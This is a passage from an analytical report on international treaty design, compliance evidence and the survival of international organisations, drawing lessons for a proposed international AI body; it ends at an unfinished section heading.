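An escape clause lets a state suspend a duty for a time, usually if it gives something up in return. The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows why that condition matters. A state gets 3 points for mutual cooperation, 5 for cheating alone and 1 for mutual cheating. If it has a discount factor of 0.6 and its partner would never forgive a breach, future cooperation is worth 3 points more today than future retaliation. In a normal year, cheating would gain the state only 2 points, so it keeps the agreement. If a rare domestic crisis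 raises the payoff from cheating alone to 7, cheating gains 4 points and loses 3, so the state breaks the agreement and cooperation ends for good.

An escape clause can prevent this if using it carries a penalty of between 2 and 3 points. Below 2, the state would use it in normal years as well. Above 3, a state in crisis would rather break the agreement outright. Rosendorff and Milner, in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2009), a study first published in 2001, use a fuller model of trade under political uncertainty and reach a similar conclusion, that the penalty should be high enough to stop states from using the clause constantly but low enough that they do not prefer a breach. In their model, the institution verifies that the state has borne the penalty, so that the others know it intends to return to the rules. The institution does not have to enforce the penalty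 itself.

States can handle uncertainty about who will gain from an agreement by giving it a fixed term. Koremenos and colleagues describe Koremenos's model, in which states try an agreement, learn from experience who benefits most, and then renegotiate. Renegotiation is more attractive when the division of gains is uncertain, and less so when random events make it hard to tell what the agreement has done. Commodity agreements, for instance, typically expired after five to seven years. The Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date, but for the first thirty years its members could change it only unanimously, after which the procedure became easier.

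Short agreements also lower the stakes of the original bargain, which eases the problem Fearon raised of states holding out for a better deal. A series of short agreements can still give states a reason to comply if they expect to renew. If they know that an agreement will end for good on a certain date, the problem of cheating in the last round returns. However, renegotiation takes time and gives each party a chance to demand a larger share. Renegotiation gets harder as the number of parties grows, so commodity agreements among about forty countries came up for renegotiation less often than monetary agreements among the Group of Seven (G7).

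Exit clauses allow a state to leave a treaty altogether, usually after giving notice. The lawyer Laurence Helfer argued in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that they work as insurance, because a government that knows it can leave may be more willing to join and to accept deeper obligations. It can also threaten to leave in order to demand changes. But if leaving is too easy, partners will hesitate to invest in the agreement. A notice period reduces this danger by giving them time to respond, much as faster detection does in the repeated game. It doesn't protect them from a state that cheats secretly before announcing its departure.

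These arguments make flexibility a plausible cause of durability, but a simple comparison of flexible and rigid treaties could mislead. If states put escape clauses into the treaties most likely to come under strain, flexible treaties might fail more often even though the clauses help. Flexible treaties might also last because they require little of their members. A useful comparison would match treaties by how much they require and how much uncertainty their members faced at signing. It would also have to distinguish treaties that collapsed from those that expired on schedule and led to new ones.

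### Mearsheimer's objection

The realist John Mearsheimer (1994/95), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argued that institutions have little independent effect on whether states go to war or keep the peace. In his view, powerful states shape institutions to suit their interests and obey them while those interests last. NATO lasted for decades and had a permanent staff and a joint command, but Mearsheimer attributed its success to American power and the Soviet threat. He credited peace in Cold War Europe to the balance between the two blocs rather than to the alliance. If he is right, an institution can last and be obeyed without being the reason states act as they do.

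This seriously challenges the theory of transaction costs, because better information helps only if states want a bargain. Mearsheimer complained that institutionalists concentrate on cheating and neglect fears about relative gains. He also thought lessons from economic cooperation would not carry over to security. A country whose trading partner cheats loses some money and can retaliate, while a country deceived about its rival's weapons may lose a war before it can respond.

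Mearsheimer also found the evidence weak. To show that an institution matters, a researcher needs a case in which states cooperated and would not have done so without it. Keohane himself found that the International Energy Agency failed in the oil crisis of 1979 and did somewhat better in 1980, under easier conditions. Lisa Martin found that the European Community helped Britain keep its partners' support for sanctions against Argentina during the Falklands War by linking the sanctions to a dispute over the budget. Mearsheimer considered this a modest success on a minor matter.

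Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, replied that information should be at least as valuable in security as in trade, since misjudging a rival's intentions is so much more dangerous there. They accepted that relative gains sometimes matter, but argued that this depends on conditions such as the number of states, and that institutions can help settle disputes over how to divide the gains by showing who is gaining what. They also agreed that power and interests explain why states create institutions, but argued that institutions, once created, can change what their members find worth doing. Otherwise, it would be hard to see why governments put so much money and effort into building them.

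The United Nations offers some support for this last point. Koremenos and colleagues note that Japan and Germany later became major economic powers but have been unable to reverse the 1944–45 decision that excluded them from permanent seats on the Security Council. An institution that simply reflected current power would have admitted them. A realist could answer that the five permanent members are protecting their own interests by refusing the change, and that countries can act outside the Council when something vital is at stake.

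The exchange did not settle how to separate an institution's effect from states' reasons for creating it. This is the selection effect again, since states may build strong institutions where they already intend to cooperate. Keohane and Martin acknowledged that institutionalists needed better evidence of when institutions matter. The most informative cases are those where a state's interest changes while the rule stays the same, or where only some of the states with similar interests belong to the regime.

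### Predictions to test

The theories overlap, so a long-lived regime with a good record supports none of them over the others. The predictions below are narrower than some of the original claims so that evidence could count against them.

| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hegemonic stability | A regime weakens as its dominant founder loses power, unless another leader replaces it | Members keep obeying costly rules for decades after the founder's decline, with no new leader |
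| Keohane's functional theory | Among regimes that lose the same leader, those that provide more information and link more issues last longer | Neither information nor linkage makes any difference to survival |
| Rational design | States build stronger central monitoring where cheating is more tempting and harder to see | Such agreements have no more monitoring than agreements on technical standards |
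| Flexible design | Among treaties of similar depth and uncertainty, those with a priced escape clause or planned renegotiation suffer fewer open breaches and collapses | Rigid treaties do as well, or frequent escapes empty the flexible ones of effect |
| Exit as insurance | More states join, or accept deeper duties, when a treaty lets them leave after notice | Exit clauses do not affect who joins or what they accept |
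| Mearsheimer's realism | When a rule conflicts with a great power's security interests, membership does not affect its behaviour | Great powers inside a regime accept security costs that similar powers outside it refuse |

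## Statistical studies of whether treaties change behaviour

If the managerial view is right, an AI body might need little more than clear rules and a helpful staff. Under the enforcement view, it could fail as soon as it required a real sacrifice, unless it could punish cheating. A high rate of compliance fits both views, so researchers have tried to measure how much of it treaties cause.

### The managerial case and the reply

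Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, share Simmons's doubts about measuring how often states comply. They ask how a statistician would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Their working assumption is that states generally tend to comply, which they find plausible for three reasons. Officials have little time, so they follow an existing rule unless something prompts them to reconsider it. Governments spend years negotiating a treaty, which lets them fit it to their interests and sometimes changes how they see those interests. Most officials also accept that law is binding.

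On this account, few breaches are deliberate. Some come from ambiguous wording, which negotiators often choose because they cannot agree on anything more precise. Others happen because states lack the capacity to comply. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it controls, and most of the rest were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. Rich countries can lack capacity too, especially when a treaty requires them to control private businesses. Iraq bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany for its secret nuclear programme, although both governments had export controls.

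Time lags explain other apparent breaches. The ozone regime began in 1985 with a promise to cooperate on research. In 1987 its members agreed to halve their consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end that consumption by the same date. A researcher who measured compliance in a single early year could easily misjudge such a regime. Chayes and Chayes also think a regime needs only an acceptable level of compliance. For example, drivers on American interstate highways average perhaps ten miles an hour over the speed limit, and most communities seem comfortable with that.

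The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk is a harder case for Chayes and Chayes, because it was widely seen as a deliberate breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, but the Soviet Union built this one about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, pointing across Siberia. The United States complained for years without leaving the treaty, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. They use the episode to show that a regime can survive a serious violation. However, the United States had linked progress on future arms agreements to the radar, so a supporter of enforcement could count the episode as a successful threat.

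The three managerial explanations also do not fit every treaty. The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, which limits air pollution in Europe, has clear wording that its members have not disputed, and it gave them enough time to meet their limits. Members with greater political capacity complied no better than the others. Something else must explain the breaches, and an obvious candidate is unwillingness to bear the cost.

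Downs and colleagues accept that the compliance record is good, but they call the inference that enforcement is unnecessary "dangerously contaminated by endogeneity and selection problems". Endogeneity here means that states choose a treaty's content as well as whether to join it. If they write shallow rules whenever they cannot punish cheating, treaties without enforcement will have good compliance records, but those records are no evidence of how a deep treaty would fare without enforcement.

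Sanctions can matter even if they are rarely used, since a threat that works does not have to be carried out. According to Downs in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, the managerial school treats formal enforcement provisions as almost irrelevant, but a treaty without them may still rest on informal threats. Downs and colleagues argue that fear of retaliation helped keep the superpowers within some arms control agreements that contained no formal penalties.

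### Article VIII of the IMF agreement

An International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule about currency payments became the main test case for separating a treaty's effect from states' reasons for joining. Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement forbids members to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports, without the IMF's approval. New members could keep existing restrictions under a transitional arrangement and choose when to accept Article VIII. The rule is unusually suitable for statistical study because all the countries belong to the same organisation, they accepted Article VIII in different years, and the IMF recorded annually which of them restricted payments.

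Simmons used these records in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000). She found that governments that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to restrict payments, even after allowing for their economic circumstances. She argued that a government would damage its reputation by breaking a legal commitment. However, the governments that accepted the duty may have already intended to keep payments free.

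An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 50 of 100 countries have reform-minded finance ministries. Without the duty, 80 percent of these reformers and 20 percent of the other countries would leave payments unrestricted. Accepting the duty raises each figure by 10 percentage points, but the reformers are much more likely to accept it.

| Finance ministry | Accepted: countries | Accepted: payments free | Did not accept: countries | Did not accept: payments free |
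|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reform-minded | 40 | 36 (90%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Other | 10 | 3 (30%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| All | 50 | 39 (78%) | 50 | 16 (32%) |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would find a gap of 46 points, but the duty accounts for only 10 of them. The other 36 come from differences between the countries that accepted the duty and those that did not. The researcher could find the true effect by comparing reformers with reformers and other countries with other countries. But nobody has a complete record of which ministries were reform-minded, and income or trade figures may be poor substitutes.

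von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tried to correct for such hidden differences. Her approach links two equations, which in simplified form are:

- A country accepts the duty if aZ + u > 0.
- It keeps payments free if bX + cD + v > 0.

Z and X are measured influences, such as economic conditions, and a and b are their weights. D is 1 for a country that has accepted the duty and 0 for one that has not, so c is the effect of accepting it. The terms u and v contain everything the researcher has not measured. A reform-minded ministry would raise both, so a researcher who estimated only the second equation would attribute some of the ministry's influence to the duty. Estimating the two equations together allows for a correlation between u and v.

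With this correction, most of the effect disappeared. Von Stein concluded that the unmeasured conditions that led states to accept Article VIII also made them more likely to comply, and that the commitment itself had "little constraining power". In her terms, the treaty mostly screened states, separating those that would comply from those that would not.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time, as it does in the table, so evidence of screening does not rule out constraint. They also criticised the estimator because it depends on an assumption about the distribution of u and v, which nobody can observe, and a wrong assumption can distort the result. They added that the estimator was statistically inconsistent, meaning its estimates might not approach the true answer even with unlimited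 data.

Simmons and Hopkins argued that most of the gap between the two estimates came from the choice of statistical model, and little from selection. They matched countries that had accepted the duty with similar countries that had not, then compared their behaviour. The estimated effect returned to roughly the size Simmons had reported in 2000.

Matching makes estimates depend less on the choice of statistical model, but it can only balance what researchers have measured. Two countries with the same income and trade but different intentions will look like a good match. The reply therefore weakens von Stein's estimate without ruling out her explanation. A modest effect of the commitment remains plausible, but no particular estimate of its size is safe to rely on, because the same historical data can yield a large effect or almost none. Few treaties offer better conditions for measurement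 than Article VIII, so estimates for most others deserve at least as much caution.

### Combining hundreds of studies

Combining many studies reduces reliance on any single one. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, searched 24,096 records, found 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries, and pooled the 82 of higher quality. The evidence covered 53 treaties and yielded 199 estimates.

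Only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. The pooled results for the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime affairs and security) showed no measurable effect. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, two of the researchers, reports that GATT was also associated with lower child labour and easier migration to new member countries. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, by contrast, was associated with more child labour.

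Trade and finance treaties have advantages besides the ease of retaliating against a single trading partner. Exporters who gain from open markets have a reason to press their own government to comply, and courts or panels can often rule on disputes. Foreign companies do not usually lose sales when a government tortures its own citizens, so nobody abroad has the same reason to retaliate. Researchers are also more likely to miss a real reduction in torture than a real change in trade, because governments hide torture, whereas customs officers routinely record trade.

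Even studies of trade only partly agree. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* (Campos, Larch and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers. The estimates varied widely in size and statistical significance, and not all were positive.

Hoffman and colleagues examined four features that negotiators can choose for treaties outside trade and finance: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were associated with better results. This favours the enforcement view, though it does not show that adding sanctions to a weak treaty would make it work. States may accept sanctions mainly when they already intend to comply, which would make sanctions look more effective than they are. They may also insist on sanctions where cheating is most tempting, which would make sanctions look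 less effective than they are.

The result could also depend on how the researchers defined enforcement. The review's published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" alongside fines and legal penalties, while Poirier and Hoffman describe enforcement as financial sanctions or expulsion. A search for formal clauses would also miss the informal threats that Downs and colleagues considered important in arms control. The protocol did specify the comparison in advance, which reduces the risk that the researchers tried many comparisons and reported only the striking one.

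Two other patterns have more than one explanation. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries tended to have larger effects. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that large forums weaken a treaty to satisfy everyone, which is close to the depth argument, but small groups of countries may also already have more in common. Studies also found larger effects at signing than at ratification or when the treaty took legal force. The researchers suggest that negotiation itself influences governments, much as Chayes and Chayes believed, but governments may instead sign when they have already begun to change policy.

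The pooled studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and torture, so the researchers converted the results to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is usually the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. If one treaty cuts child labour by 2 percent with a standard error of 0.5 points, its Z is 4. If another cuts it by 20 percent with a standard error of 10 points, its Z is only 2. The first treaty scores twice as high with a tenth of the effect because its standard error is much smaller. Z-statistics therefore show where evidence of an effect is strongest, but they are a poor guide to how much each kind of treaty achieves.

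Pooling studies also cannot remove a bias they share. The legal scholars Chilton and Posner illustrate the problem by plotting ratifications of the Convention against Torture beside an index of state repression from 1950 to 2010. If ratification and respect for human rights rise over the same decades for separate reasons, a careless researcher will credit the treaty with the improvement. Repeated yearly observations can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because a country's record usually resembles the previous year's.

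Bias can also make treaties look less effective than they are. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties to win diplomatic rewards while facing few consequences for ignoring them. If so, the worse records of signatories may partly reflect which governments signed. A treaty may also lead officials and charities to look harder for child labour, so that recorded cases rise even as child labour falls. Nearly every country has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, leaving few non-members for comparison.

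Failure to detect an effect is therefore weaker evidence against a treaty than a measured effect of zero. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties have "either not worked or have been insufficiently studied", yet they advise against any treaty outside trade and finance that lacks enforcement mechanisms. Their results justify doubting that transparency or complaint procedures alone will change behaviour, but they don't support so general a rule about future treaties on new subjects.

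### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

An average across security treaties could hide the effect of one that works. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) studies the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), whose subject most resembles what advocates want from a strict AI agreement. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the IAEA.

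*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, notes that only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty and that no country has succeeded in producing nuclear weapons while subject to it and its safeguards. This record does not by itself show that the treaty changes behaviour, because a government that wants the bomb has good reason to stay out, or to leave before it finishes one. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* refers to 13 earlier statistical studies, which reached a variety of results.

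Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to measure the preferences that lead states to join treaties. Their method, which Lupu had earlier applied to human rights agreements, treats the decision to ratify a treaty much like a vote in a parliament. Political scientists can place legislators on a scale by observing who votes with whom. Similarly, they can use a country's record of joining or refusing many treaties to estimate its general attitude to such commitments, called its ideal point.

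The researchers then used ideal points and other characteristics to estimate each country's probability of ratifying the NPT, called its propensity score. If two countries each had a 70 percent chance of ratifying but only one did, comparing them is fairer than comparing an average member with an average outsider. PoliSciData's *Treaty Preferences Reveal True Impact of International Agreements?* describes combining ideal points with this kind of matching as a way to avoid mistaking existing differences between members and non-members for a treaty's effect.

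After this adjustment, Fuhrmann and Lupu found that countries that had ratified the NPT were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They suggested that the regime gives members information about each other's capabilities and intentions, so members have more to lose by cheating, and that domestic politics can make it harder for a government to break its commitment. The information argument is close to Keohane's.

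The finding is better evidence than the treaty's raw record, but it rests on few cases because nuclear weapons programmes are rare. If 4 in 100 comparable countries would start one without a treaty and 2 in 100 with it, the treaty would halve the risk, but the difference would be only two countries. Reclassifying one of them, or changing the recorded start date of its programme, could noticeably change the estimate.

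The title of a CSIS paper raises the possibility that the effect of the NPT is "a fundamentally unidentified question". An effect is unidentified if the available data could fit several different answers and more data of the same kind would not help. The NPT's effect comes close to this because more than 130 states had joined by the early 1990s, and the holdouts included countries with an unusually strong interest in nuclear weapons. Researchers using matching cannot find a convincing NPT member to compare with India, for example, if no member had the same rivals and ambitions.

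A country's behaviour towards other treaties may also reveal little about how much it fears a nuclear neighbour, and that fear could determine both whether it joins the NPT and whether it builds a bomb. Timing is another problem, because a government may give up its nuclear ambitions before it ratifies. The regime may also affect countries outside it. If suppliers refuse to sell sensitive technology to non-members, both members and non-members will find it harder to build weapons, and comparing the two groups will miss that part of the treaty's influence.

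Of these objections, unmeasured ambition and late ratification make the treaty look more effective than it was, while restrictions on outsiders make it look less effective. Fuhrmann and Lupu give good reason to doubt that the NPT had no effect, but their method cannot separate the treaty's effect from that of pressure from powerful allies, because both often affected the same countries.

### From past treaties to an AI agreement

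None of the treaties in these studies limits AI development, so applying the results requires judging which of them an AI agreement would resemble. An agreement on common technical standards might be closer to a trade treaty, because it could give companies easier access to foreign markets. A ceiling on training runs would be closer to arms control. But it would also require governments to regulate private developers, as environmental treaties require them to regulate polluters, so a government could want to comply and still fail. The average effect of trade treaties would be too optimistic a forecast for such a ceiling, and the average for security treaties would leave out much of the difficulty of controlling private companies.

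Averages also count every country equally. Suppose that 60 countries sign a limit on training runs and only three of them have companies capable of exceeding it. If all three governments let their companies do so, the other 57 countries will still comply, and the compliance rate will be 95 percent even though the treaty has failed completely. A study that compared members with outsiders could be just as misleading. If the three countries stayed out, members would carry out fewer large training runs than outsiders, even though the treaty had changed nobody's plans.

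Countries that stay out of an AI agreement would be a poor comparison group for other reasons too. They might refuse to join because they expected to take the lead, distrusted inspections or had no AI industry to regulate, and each of these could affect their behaviour with or without a treaty. They might also change their plans in response to the treaty, speeding up while members held back or slowing down because they no longer feared losing a race. In either case, their conduct would not show what the members would have done without an agreement.

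Negotiators could make a treaty's effects easier to evaluate by having governments and companies record their planned training runs before the terms are settled, and by starting duties on different dates for otherwise similar members. Researchers could then compare a member's conduct with its earlier plans and with the conduct of members whose duties had not yet begun. There would still be very few leading developers to compare, and governments may be unwilling to reveal plans that they regard as a military or commercial advantage.

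## How long international organisations last

Researchers can usually find out whether an international organisation still exists, whereas they can only estimate what a treaty changes. Their records go back to 1815. An international AI body would have to survive changes of government and quarrels among its members, so the fate of earlier organisations gives a rough idea of its chances. Estimates of survival vary widely, partly because researchers define the end of an organisation differently.

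### Counting the organisations that ended

The broadest count, by the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, covers 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 percent, had ceased to exist. She counted an organisation as dead if its members had dissolved, merged or replaced it, if its treaty had expired, or if it had shown no activity for ten years. In about 100 of the 218 cases, another body took over, as the United Nations did from the League of Nations. About a fifth of the 561 ended without a successor.

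The organisations that ended lasted 23 years on average, and about half ended within 20 years of their founding. That average understates how long a new organisation can be expected to last, because it leaves out those still running. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) used a method that accounts for these and found a median survival time of about 65 years.

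Many organisations end during international upheavals. A quarter of those in existence ended in the 1930s and 29 percent in the 1940s, compared with 5 percent in the 1980s. The figure rose to 18 percent in the 1990s, after the Cold War. *What Kills International Organizations?*, a later study by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, also emphasises external shocks. But of the 47 organisations that existed just before the First World War, 31 were still working after 1929, so a shock alone cannot explain which ones end.

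Debre and Dijkstra examined why some organisations survive and others die, using a sample of 150 that covered 1815 to 2014. By 2014, 36 had died outright, 16 had been replaced by a new organisation, 9 had been absorbed into an existing one, and 89 were still running. Wars between members, economic downturns and shifts in power among members did not significantly predict which ones died.

### Existing and working

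Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, asked whether surviving organisations do their job. She studied 70 organisations that promote free trade among their members, from 1948 to 2013. She counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded with each other at least as much as a standard economic model predicts from the size of their economies, the distance between them and similar factors. She called it a zombie if it was active but its members traded less than predicted. Organisations were alive in about 52 percent of her observations, zombies in 38 percent and dead in 10 percent.

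Each year of an organisation's life counts separately in those shares, so an organisation that drifts for forty years counts ten times as much as one that functions for four. An organisation can also recover. The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African states, held no full meeting between 1994 and 2012, and then resumed.

Suppose states set up 100 organisations, half with large staffs and half with small ones. Fifty years later, 20 no longer exist and another 30 do almost nothing.

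| Organisations | Dissolved | Idle | Active | Still exist | Still work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with large staffs | 2 | 23 | 25 | 96% | 50% |
| 50 with small staffs | 18 | 7 | 25 | 64% | 50% |
| All 100 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 80% | 50% |

In this example, 80 percent of organisations survive if they only have to exist, and 50 percent if they also have to be working. A large staff seems to help a great deal by the first measure and not at all by the second, because it only keeps idle organisations open. A study that records only whether an organisation exists would not show that these organisations are idle.

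Trade is a rough measure of what an organisation does. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) made little progress in freeing trade, but it turned to security in 1990 and is now widely thought to have the most effective peacekeeping arrangements in Africa. Members may also trade heavily for reasons unrelated to their organisation. In a more recent policy brief, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's current meetings and activities with its past ones. That would reveal a decline, but a body that had done little from the start would look normal. An AI body would be even harder to classify, since no standard model predicts how many dangerous training runs would have taken place without it.

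### What goes with survival

Debre and Dijkstra's strongest result concerns staff. Organisations with more than 50 permanent staff were much less likely to die outright. The researchers modelled the hazard rate, which is roughly the chance that an organisation that has lasted until a given year will end in that year. In simplified form,

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(bS),

where h₀(t) is the hazard for an organisation of age t with a small staff, S is 1 if the staff is large and 0 if it is small, and b is the effect of staff size. In their combined model for 1945–2014, b is −2.22, which makes the multiplier e^(bS) about 0.11 for a large organisation. If a small organisation had a 2 percent chance of ending in a particular year, an otherwise similar large one would have a chance of about 0.2 percent. The estimate is imprecise, however. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a multiplier of about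 0.02 to one of about 0.59.

Only four large organisations in the sample died. Debre and Dijkstra include the League of Nations, which Eilstrup-Sangiovanni treats as replaced, and with just 36 deaths in the data, such classifications can affect the results. The League, the Rhineland Commission and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, all ended after major upheavals. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, worked on the subject closest to AI. It closed because its field was changing rapidly and it faced competition from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture organisation. Beyond this sample, *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies 21 major organisations that have ended since 1815, a much lower rate than for minor ones.

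A large staff could plausibly help an organisation survive. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency campaigned for larger pledges from other governments and stayed open. But Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge that major powers may invest in the organisations they intend to keep, in which case that support would explain both the large staff and the survival.

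The researchers' method may also exaggerate how much staff size affects survival. They classified each organisation once, using the last year with available data. Exact staff numbers were missing for a third of the sample, mostly organisations that had failed, and the researchers classified these as small unless the literature suggested a large staff. A failed organisation could therefore be classified as small partly because few people had written about it. Older yearbooks showed that most organisations stayed in the same category throughout their lives, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. The researchers also added six prominent organisations to their random sample, including the UN and the IMF, and all six are still running.

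Gray's results suggest that the quality of the staff matters as well as the number. Trade organisations were more often alive if their secretariats had real autonomy and were in cities where people wanted to live. She judged a city's appeal by the extra pay that the US State Department gives its employees for hardship. CARICOM, the Caribbean trade organisation based in Georgetown, Guyana, struggled to recruit senior staff as crime there grew worse. But trouble in a host country could also reduce trade among the members, and the organisation would then score badly however good its staff were.

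Treaty flexibility, which theorists of treaty design recommend, had little connection with survival. Debre and Dijkstra recorded whether founding treaties allowed escape, withdrawal or amendment, left the mandate vague, or provided for majority voting. Only majority voting had a clear association with survival. Organisations with it were more likely to die in roughly their first ten years and less likely to die after that.

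This is a weak test of the theory, because most of the treaties had withdrawal and amendment clauses, which left few rigid treaties for comparison. The researchers also did not examine whether using an escape clause had adverse consequences. And organisations can adapt without changing their treaties. Many people thought before the 2008 financial crisis that the IMF had outlived its usefulness, but its staff helped give it a new role in managing capital flows and lending to rich countries. The ability to adapt may therefore matter even if flexible treaty terms do not predict survival.

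Membership, subject and age are also associated with survival in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data. Global organisations lasted much longer than regional ones, and European regional organisations were about seven times as likely to end. A large and varied membership may protect an organisation from a crisis in one region, but successful organisations also attract members. Those that survived the First World War and still exist grew from an average of 18 members in 1914 to 125 in 2015. Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect of membership after allowing for staff and other factors. If size does help organisations survive, designers face a trade-off, because the pooled treaty studies found larger effects among smaller groups of countries.

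Technical and scientific organisations were among the least likely to end. The International Telecommunication Union dates from 1865 and the Universal Postal Union from 1874, and both provide standards that nearly every country needs. Security organisations were the most likely to end without a successor. Organisations with broad mandates were also more likely to survive, since they can move to new tasks, while a body devoted to one commodity depends on that market. An AI body that set technical standards would therefore be more likely to last than one with the same staff and budget that limited what states could build.

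Older organisations are less likely to end, but they may not grow stronger with age. In a group of 50 fragile organisations, each with a 10 percent chance of ending each year, and 50 sturdy ones, each with a 1 percent chance, 5.5 percent would end in the first year. After twenty years, most of the fragile ones would have ended and the annual rate would be about 2.2 percent, although no organisation had become safer. Surviving its first decade would therefore not necessarily protect a new AI body.

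### When members leave

States withdrew from international organisations 387 times between 1914 and 2022, according to *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026). That is three or four withdrawals a year across all countries and organisations, and the number has not been rising. Threats to leave are much more common, but by some calculations governments carry out only about 10 percent of them. In 2018, for example, the United States moved to leave the Universal Postal Union, then negotiated lower costs and stayed.

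Some researchers interpret most withdrawals as a form of bargaining. A state is more likely to leave if its preferences have moved away from those of the other members, because it is then less likely to get its way inside the organisation. It is also more likely to leave if its power is declining, since its position would be weaker later. About half of the states that leave return later. Populism and nationalism did not consistently predict withdrawal.

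Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found that international organisations with more authority had more withdrawals, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no such link, and neither did Dijkstra and Ghassim. If Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild are right, giving an AI body the power to inspect and punish could lead members to leave.

The evidence on whether other states follow a departing member is also mixed. In 2019 von Borzyskowski and Vabulas identified contagion as one of the main drivers of withdrawal, but in 2026 they wrote that it is not the norm. Departures sometimes cluster, often because of wider turmoil or because one country leaves several organisations at once. Both findings could be right. If one departure tripled every other member's yearly chance of leaving, from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, an organisation with 100 members would still lose only about one member every three years.

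von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, examined the effect on 532 organisations from 1909 onwards. On average, withdrawals did not measurably raise the risk that an organisation would end, and even the loss of several members had no strong association with it. The departure of founding members did raise the risk. The departure of economically powerful states, by contrast, went with survival. The researchers suggest that such an exit can prompt reforms or unite the remaining members, and that the powerful state may come back. Another possibility is that powerful states tend to belong to large, well-funded organisations that would have lasted anyway. The average result also needs caution, because the researchers treated a failure to detect an effect as support for their hypothesis.

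### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The United States helped found many international organisations and is economically powerful, so these findings have opposite implications for its current withdrawals. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) quotes a February 2025 executive order calling for a review of every intergovernmental organisation the country belonged to. A presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 then announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN.

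von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call the length of the list unprecedented. But the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful of those are on it, including the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. The government has also announced its departure from the World Health Organization and UNESCO, and the UNESCO exit takes effect on 31 December 2026.

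Many of the 66 bodies therefore fall outside the main survival studies, which leave out bodies that other organisations created. Shanks, Jacobson and Kaplan found that such offshoots ended at a significantly higher rate between 1981 and 1992 than organisations that states founded directly. An AI body created by a UN resolution would be an offshoot, so the 39 percent figure could understate its risk of ending.

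UNESCO has lost American support before. The United States left in the 1980s, returned in 2003, stopped paying its contributions in 2011, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. UNESCO had a budget crisis after 2011 but stayed open. This fits Keohane's expectation that a regime can outlast the dominance of its founder. However, he was mainly concerned with a leading power that declines, and a power that leaves withdraws its money much more suddenly. The other members may also have expected the United States to return, which would have given them a reason to keep UNESCO going, so a departure that everybody believed to be permanent would be a harder test.

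Counts of surviving organisations will be slow to show any damage. Under the ten-year rule, a body that stopped meeting after 2026 would not count as dead until 2036. Budgets, vacant posts, meetings and completed work would show a decline sooner, especially if researchers compared them with their levels before the exit.

Many bodies are losing the same powerful member, the United States, at about the same time, so the withdrawals could also help test Keohane's prediction that information and linked issues keep a body working. The comparison would be imperfect because the United States chose which bodies to leave and may have picked the ones it valued least.

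## The main designs proposed for an international AI body

An AI body could survive the departure of a powerful member and still achieve little, because only a few countries have companies that build frontier models. The proposed designs deal with this problem differently, and they are easiest to compare by what states would agree to do, who checks compliance, what a violator loses, and why a major power would stay once membership became burdensome.

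### Certifying countries and closing markets

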